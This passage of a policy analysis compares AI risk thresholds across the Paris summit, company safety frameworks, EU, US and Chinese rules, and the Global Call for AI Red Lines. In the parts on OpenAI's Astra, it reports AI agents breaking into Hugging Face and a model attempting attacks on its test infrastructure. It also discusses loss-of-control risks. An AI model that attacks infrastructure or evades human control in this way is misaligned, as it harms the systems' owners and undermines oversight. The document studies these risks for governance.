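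At the meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held in Paris, experts discussed whether AI could borrow from these industries. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, the organisers' account, reports that participants raised two difficulties. Frontier systems are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee how people will use them. Other participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people started to discuss thresholds for it.

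This reply answers the point about novelty well, at least as a reason to start early, but the nuclear precedent suggests that the work might take a long time. The US safety goals that Koessler and colleagues cite date from 1983, about 25 years after the country's first nuclear power station opened. Reactor engineers could also estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Past failure rates are a poorer guide to AI misuse, because someone trying to misuse a model will look for the weakest safeguard.

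The reply doesn't address the point about general-purpose systems. A reactor does one job in one place, and the US goals cover individual risk to people living within one mile of the plant and risk to society within 50 miles. Harm from an AI model could occur anywhere. Koessler and colleagues would respond by narrowing the threshold, for instance to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream developer could be held accountable. That seems right, and it means the comparison supports a threshold for, say, biological attacks much better than a single threshold for AI as a whole.

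Even then, ministers could not simply copy an existing limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. For the transport of dangerous substances, a UK body considered one in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office considered even one in a billion unacceptable. The difference in activities may explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it.

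### Interim thresholds and the meeting before the summit

Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan, in CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, argued that governments should not wait for better estimates. They wanted countries in Paris to agree that international thresholds were necessary and to adopt interim ones based on whether a model can:

- facilitate biological synthesis;
- replicate itself;
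- alter and improve its own code.

They would have combined these with an upper limit on training compute. They cited the EU and US figures as precedents but did not choose one. Experts would later turn the descriptions into quantitative benchmarks where possible. By the end of 2025, each country would have a national body to implement the thresholds and ensure compliance.

CFG called these "risk thresholds", but they are capability and compute thresholds, since none includes a probability of harm. Leaving out probabilities made them much easier to adopt by February 2025. Behrens and Özcan pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce. The weakness is that the descriptions don't specify how much of each ability is too much. A model that fixes a bug in its own training code has in some sense improved its code, and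 ministers who adopted this wording would still have needed someone to decide whether the fix crossed the threshold.

The expert meeting took place on 7 February, three days before the summit, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), shows a two-hour session with two panels. The speakers included:

- Jade Leung of the UK institute, Jan Brauner of the EU AI Office and Karine Perset of the OECD, who presented the survey;
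- Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Maeve Ryan of Meta and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body;
- Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, both non-profits;
- Veronique Rouyer of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and Peng Wei, who teaches aerospace engineering at George Washington University.

No speaker came from a Chinese institution or the US government, so the meeting could not have tested whether the two leading AI powers would accept a common threshold.

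Participants broadly agreed that a threshold is useful only if somebody can assess a model against it, and they saw value in combining several types of evaluation, including studies with human volunteers. They noted that developers had mostly chosen the same areas for their capability thresholds: cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They took this as a sign of emerging consensus but also warned of groupthink, and wanted developers to keep reassessing the list. They cautioned against applying one standard of evidence to every area, because cybercrime, unlike autonomous AI, is an established problem.

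The meeting left fundamental questions open, including how to measure each type of threshold without making it easy to game, how to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold, and how to build consensus between AI specialists and other experts. Another was what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, which the Seoul ministers had also left open nine months before. The organisers presented the meeting as the start of a process and invited further research, and ministers had no draft to consider.

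### The statement and the two refusals

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set out six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The most concrete results were a platform to support public-interest AI projects and plans for observatories on AI's effects on employment and energy use.

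One short paragraph deals with safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which in diplomatic language is weaker than endorsing them. They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention thresholds, red lines or the promise ministers made in Seoul to develop proposals.

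Some critics found the text weak even on the subjects it covered. *Leaked*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer about a leaked draft, criticized the draft for proposing only observatories in response to AI's effects on energy and workers. Nick Moës, who runs the non-profit The Future Society, welcomed the energy observatory but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

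The list of signatories from the AI Action Summit (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later put the total at 64. China signed, although it had stayed out of the agreements in Seoul. The United Kingdom and the United States had signed in Seoul but refused to sign in Paris.

The UK government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration but said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July and added that the UK had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said in the BBC's *UK and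 US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

The UK's security objection is hard to assess. The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, but according to a note attached to it, so did the texts of the previous summits, which the UK had hosted or co-hosted. However, a terrorist's misuse of a civilian model is also a matter of national security, and the Paris statement contained much less about that than the Seoul text did. If this was the objection, the UK wanted a text closer to the one it had helped to write in 2024.

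Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately give a reason. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that Washington had questioned the wording on "sustainable and inclusive" AI. Downing Street denied that the UK's decision had anything to do with this. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025) quotes US vice president JD Vance's warning to the summit that heavy regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". This fits the evidence that the UK wanted more on security and the US administration was hostile to regulation.

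### Why there were no thresholds

Immature science, the most obvious explanation, accounts for the lack of a numerical threshold but not for the lack of any threshold at all. The OECD's respondents thought that existing evaluations were too limited (1.21), that experts had not agreed on how AI would cause many of the harms (1.06), and that it was unclear which safeguards would suffice for a given capability (1.13). But the Seoul ministers had promised only proposals for consideration, which could have been as rough as the CFG list. Companies were already publishing capability thresholds based on the same science.

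Political change in Washington and London probably mattered less than the two refusals suggest. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, when most of the preparation was over. The text was nearly final by 7 February, when the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to national delegations as the version "to be adopted". The expert meeting on thresholds took place that same day, and Vance spoke four days later. The new administration may have weakened the text during those three weeks, or other governments may have anticipated its objections, but there is no public evidence that anyone removed a passage on thresholds.

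The British government had changed earlier, in July 2024. The new government may have stopped pushing for thresholds, but it is unlikely to have turned against them. Its own AI institute co-organised the meeting on thresholds, and the government complained that the Paris text did too little on security.

The host's priorities explain more. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, President Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, wrote that the summit would focus on "the future of our societies". Severe risks shared a crowded agenda with jobs, energy, culture and access to computing. But France had signed the Seoul statement, and Bouverot said she wanted concrete actions instead of further voluntary commitments. The subject also had an official place, since Agnes Delaborde, who chaired the summit's working group on safety, helped open the session on thresholds. And the UK signed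 separate agreements, which shows that a smaller group of governments could adopt its own text in Paris. The Seoul signatories could have done the same for thresholds, even if the host wanted the main statement to be about something else.

To adopt thresholds in Paris, governments would have needed a draft, and nobody was responsible for writing one, though there were plenty of groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier, describes a summit working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, which met for seven months. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who co-chaired the group, had it map what AI governance should cover, from technical standards to public policy. The group then compiled a review of existing initiatives, which the co-chairs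 did not publish because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify what the organisations had reported about themselves. They described the group's discussions about making standards and policies compatible across countries as important but inconclusive.

This group had the members and the time to draft proposals on thresholds, but its task was different. The OECD had gathered relevant evidence, but the ministers had not asked it for a proposal. The scientific report on advanced AI did have a mandate from governments, and it came out in January 2025, in time for the summit. The best explanation for why Paris had nothing to adopt is probably that nobody had a similar mandate for thresholds.

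## 2025 and 2026: the thresholds that companies and governments wrote for themselves

The Paris summit set no shared threshold, and companies and national authorities kept writing their own. METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework in December 2025, the same number as in March. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares eight large developers, lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one.

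### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it could open a route with no precedent. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

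A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model at this level needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

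A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the pathogens that US health authorities place in their most dangerous class. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without a human. In either case, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard.

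Anthropic also has two thresholds, usually called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A team with millions of dollars would then no longer have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

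Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July 2026, does not require the company to stop when a model reaches CB-1 or CB-2. At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting for users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against theft. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

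Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in September 2025, bases its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons on expected harm. A model reaches the threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The first cyber threshold applies the same test to high-impact cyberattacks. When a model reaches either threshold, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. Expected harm combines probability and severity, so these thresholds are closer to risk thresholds than those in the other two frameworks, but they don't include a number.

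### Cyberattacks

The Seoul ministers gave no example of a severe cyber risk, but every member of the Frontier Model Forum now has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum also notes that setting and evaluating thresholds for these threats can be difficult.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Reaching the threshold triggers security controls, misuse safeguards before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

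A model can again reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. As in biology, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

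Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic put its cyber tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. It describes the scaling policy as its voluntary view of best practice. A working group that compared only voluntary policies would therefore miss these tiers.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

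OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

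These results are impressive, but they do not show how many systems count as "many". OpenAI reached its conclusion from the evidence as a whole. A shared threshold with the same wording would need a list of target systems or an agreed way to choose them. Without one, two evaluators could accept the same test results and still disagree about the level.

OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported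 that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had counted OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical as a red line already in operation. In practice the promise worked as a condition, and OpenAI judged for itself when it had met it. OpenAI did not say when it had specified safeguards of the Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work it continued in August was consistent with the rule. The threshold's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both in explaining the delays.

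There is some evidence that the safeguards improved. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse, about one in twelve. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests and decided what result was good enough.

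OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of waiting until a model meets the company's safety standards.

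### Anthropic's biological findings and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's main threshold decisions in 2026 concerned biology. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, the company thought the earlier Claude Mythos Preview had probably also crossed CB-1.

The CB-2 finding depends on wording that Anthropic had changed in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold was about assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that saved such a team months of work without replacing the specialist might well have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one. The new threshold describes the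 danger more precisely, but it also appears harder to reach.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

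Anthropic cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

It still commits to delay in two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

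- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

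A model that reached CB-2 without crossing the research threshold would not trigger either commitment. In April, the company made what it describes as a minor change (Anthropic, 2026), clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. But other developers and governments cannot rely on a pause that is optional.

The argument from competition has some force, because a unilateral pause does little for total risk if rivals catch up within months. But it also encourages the recklessness that Koessler and colleagues warned can result when companies count rivals' models as baseline risk. Anthropic tries to limit this by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Anthropic must also explain the comparison. A marginal-risk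 provision in OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. An international threshold would address the cause of the problem, because it would apply to rivals too.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the part on severe risks over nine months, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

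Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk before it can call that risk acceptable. The tiers are based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so there is always a next level to test for. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it leaves a safety margin for error. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company can use other criteria if it justifies them.

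Measure 4.2 links these tiers to decisions about the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises it as making development, release and use depend on whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Code requires every signatory to consider CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it lets each company decide where to set its tiers.

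OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU and California rules. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the third has the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. By that wording, Astra is already in the top tier. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier or justify another criterion.

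### California, New York and the federal order

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

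New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The death and dollar figures define how severe an event must be, but neither state specifies a probability, so the figures are only half of a risk threshold. "Foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The figures mainly determine which risks a developer must cover in its published framework, and the developer still chooses the capability thresholds. Anthropic, which endorsed the California law, argued that it prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is a real benefit, but companies can still abandon a commitment openly, as Anthropic did in February.

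In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump gave several federal departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models receive that designation after consulting other officials.

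Designation imposes no obligations on the developer. Under a voluntary framework, a company can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it has no threshold for biological weapons.

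This is the only threshold here that a government body measures and applies itself, which removes the developer's conflict of interest. But because the threshold is classified, other countries cannot compare it with their own. US officials could perhaps share the method with close allies, but they could hardly include it in a text for a summit that China attends.

### Chinese frameworks

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The hazards it covers include loss of control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people have adopted it. The framework is guidance and has no numerical limit on capability or harm.

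In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more detailed framework for developers. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a red line, which marks an intolerable risk, means suspending deployment or development. The framework covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and several forms of loss of control.

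Its red lines depend on a model's capability, the source of the threat, and the setting in which people use the model. The same model could therefore cross a red line on an open website but not in a secure laboratory. Despite their name, these red lines are conditional thresholds like those of Western companies.

### The thresholds compared

| Framework or rule | Hazards | Unit of measurement | What it triggers | Who decides |
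|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, self-improvement | Described capabilities at two levels | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt until safeguards are specified | Company leaders, with an internal advisory group and oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Biological and chemical, sabotage by AI, automated research | Described capabilities; speed of AI progress | Stronger protections; delay only in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also board and trust |
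| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Uplift that adds expected harm | Security measures; safety case before release | Company |
| EU *Code of Practice* | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Measurable tiers that each company defines | No release or further development unless the risk is acceptable | Company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
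| California and New York laws | CBRN, cyber, serious crime by AI, loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Published framework and incident reports | Company sets thresholds; state enforces disclosure |
| White House order | Cyber | Classified benchmark | Voluntary early access for government | Director of the NSA |
| China's Framework 2.0 | CBRN and missile weapons, cyber, loss of control, others | Use, intelligence and scale of a system | Recommended safeguards | Guidance, with no binding decision |
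| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Biological and chemical, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Capability, threat source and setting | Yellow: stronger safeguards. Red: suspension | Developer |

Every row of the table except the US order covers biological and chemical weapons and some form of loss of control. Only Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves out cyberattacks, because the company deals with them elsewhere. Chinese and Western authors chose much the same hazards without negotiating a list. A working group could probably agree on these hazards quickly and then spend most of its time on the threshold levels.

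### Identical words, different levels

The companies' thresholds are hard to compare because the same word can refer to different levels. For example, OpenAI uses "critical" for its higher threshold, while Google DeepMind calls every threshold a critical capability level, including ones closer to OpenAI's High. A summit text that required action at "critical" capabilities would therefore bind Google DeepMind much earlier than OpenAI.

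Definitions of "severe" and "catastrophic" vary even more. The California law's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary framework sets it at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic's CB-2 at a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which killed millions. OpenAI's compliance framework gives California's figure as more than 50 fatalities, which leaves out serious injuries. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would therefore exceed the law's threshold but not OpenAI's version of it.

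OpenAI's two documents define severe harm using dollar amounts that differ more than a hundredfold, yet their main capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks are identical. If OpenAI had derived those thresholds from an acceptable level of harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, a much lower limit on harm should have produced stricter thresholds. More likely, the company chose recognisable steps in capability and added the legal definition afterwards.

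Uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares CB-2 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and gives no baseline for CB-1. Suppose a novice succeeds at a task 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 6% with an existing chatbot and 12% with a new model. The new model's uplift is sixfold against the 2021 tools but only twofold against the existing chatbot. Fixing the baseline year avoids a problem that could arise if the baseline moved forward with each release, where a series of models could each double the success rate without any of them reaching a threefold threshold.

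Both companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This speedup matters for loss of control because safeguards may not keep pace. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is reached when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

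In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, a year brings two years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold speed would bring 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, growth if it lasted a full year. The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but a threefold acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining well below OpenAI's.

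Anthropic has found its own definition difficult to apply. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other factors could continue to offset the acceleration from AI. A government worried about how much research humans still control might want the opposite rule.

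OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

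To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number and does not depend on a list of dangerous tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Like training compute, perplexity has no direct connection to any particular harm.

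## September 2025 to February 2026: the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the New Delhi summit

After the Paris summit, nobody in government was responsible for the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Campaigners made the next attempt to set shared limits. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

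### The call and its deadline

The call is four paragraphs long. Its signatories warn of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, fifteen months after the call was published. They want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

The organisers' own timetable was more modest. They suggested that states endorse some initial red lines in New Delhi in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva define a fuller set in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations on the red lines or a group of willing ministers would start negotiating a treaty. Even if every step went to plan, negotiations would only have started by the end of 2026, and enforceable rules would still be far off.

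More than 200 people and 50 organisations supported the call at its launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. By July 2026 it had the support of over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Former presidents of Colombia and Ireland signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

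The signatories include people from both leading AI powers and from the industry, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Their employers did not sign, and neither did any government. The Chinese developer Z.ai did sign, although it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, so a signature is weak evidence that a company would accept a binding red line.

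### Ten candidate lines

By July 2026 the campaign's website listed ten examples of possible red lines. The first six in the table restrict how people use AI, and the last four restrict the systems themselves.

| Candidate line | What it would prohibit | Precedent that the campaign cites for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | US and Chinese leaders' agreement of 2024 |
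| Autonomous weapons | Killing without meaningful human control and accountability | None |
| Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation that 193 states adopted |
| Impersonation | Systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI | None |
| Children's safety | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | None |
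| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate their development | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Chinese and US scientists' consensus |
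| Termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control | Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text |

Governments have accepted some version of the lines on nuclear command, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. The campaign can cite only scientists and civil society groups in support of the lines on self-replication and termination. Yet these two lines relate most closely to the loss of human oversight, which the Seoul ministers named as a severe risk.

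The cyber red line depends partly on how quickly defenders fix flaws. It covers the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles", so an unchanged model could cross it if software companies became slower at patching. Evaluators would need to measure both the model's pace and the speed of patching.

The campaign does not endorse any of the ten. Its organisers argue that scientists and diplomats have to define the lines together, and that experts in each field should help draft them. Leaving the list open probably also made the call easier to sign, since people concerned about autonomous weapons or self-improving AI can support the same four paragraphs even if they disagree about which line to negotiate first. But it also left governments that liked the call with no text to adopt.

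### The research agenda

CeSIA tried to fill this gap with a research agenda that it published after the launch. The agenda asked for work on several fronts:

- Choosing lines: researchers would survey experts or citizens, compare the costs and benefits of each line, and look for dangers that rival states themselves fear.
- Legal drafting: lawyers would write model legislation and treaty language, with a way to update the technical parts as the science changes.
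- Standards: analysts would merge the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks into one minimum that every major developer could be said to support already.
- Risk modelling: specialists would estimate how AI capabilities lead to harm, and use the method of Koessler and colleagues to derive capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk.

It also called for work on verification, on what governments should do when a system crosses a line, and on forecasts of when models would reach each line.

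CeSIA suggested that the merger of company thresholds start with automated AI research, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had a threshold for it. Anthropic's threshold at the time was a roughly 1,000-fold rise within one year in effective training compute, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. That was about two years of growth at the estimated rate for 2018 to early 2024, 35-fold a year. By July 2026, Anthropic's example of a normal year implied a threshold of only 81-fold. A merged standard based on the earlier number would have been out of date within a year, so a working group that took this route would have to keep revising its text or persuade companies to stop changing their thresholds.

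CeSIA also acknowledged in the agenda that some red lines could do more harm than good. For example, it thought that a ban on models as capable as GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake, although OpenAI had been nervous about releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-2, in 2019. CeSIA recommended concentrating on severe international risks.

### The Athens Roundtable session

The largest discussion of red lines that the organisers have documented took place in London on 4 December 2025, in a closed session at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law conference. The session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, AI safety institutes, frontier AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on the discussion.

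Facilitators divided the participants into groups and asked them which AI risks should never be permitted. Each group considered whether a red line against those risks would be politically feasible, whether anyone could measure a violation, and how clearly the line could be defined. The groups then looked for opportunities to advance these red lines in the short, medium and long term. The Future Society transcribed the discussions, removed the speakers' names and analysed the transcripts using a software platform.

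The analysis produced seven areas of unacceptable risk, which The Future Society did not rank:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and harm to children;
- loss of control;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- violations of human rights and justice, such as AI deciding criminal sentences.

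The specific lines within each area had notable support but not full consensus. Some were very broad. One would ban AI systems from updating their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) while in use. Another would let AI recommend actions in critical infrastructure but never carry them out without a human. This could also rule out automation that operators consider safe.

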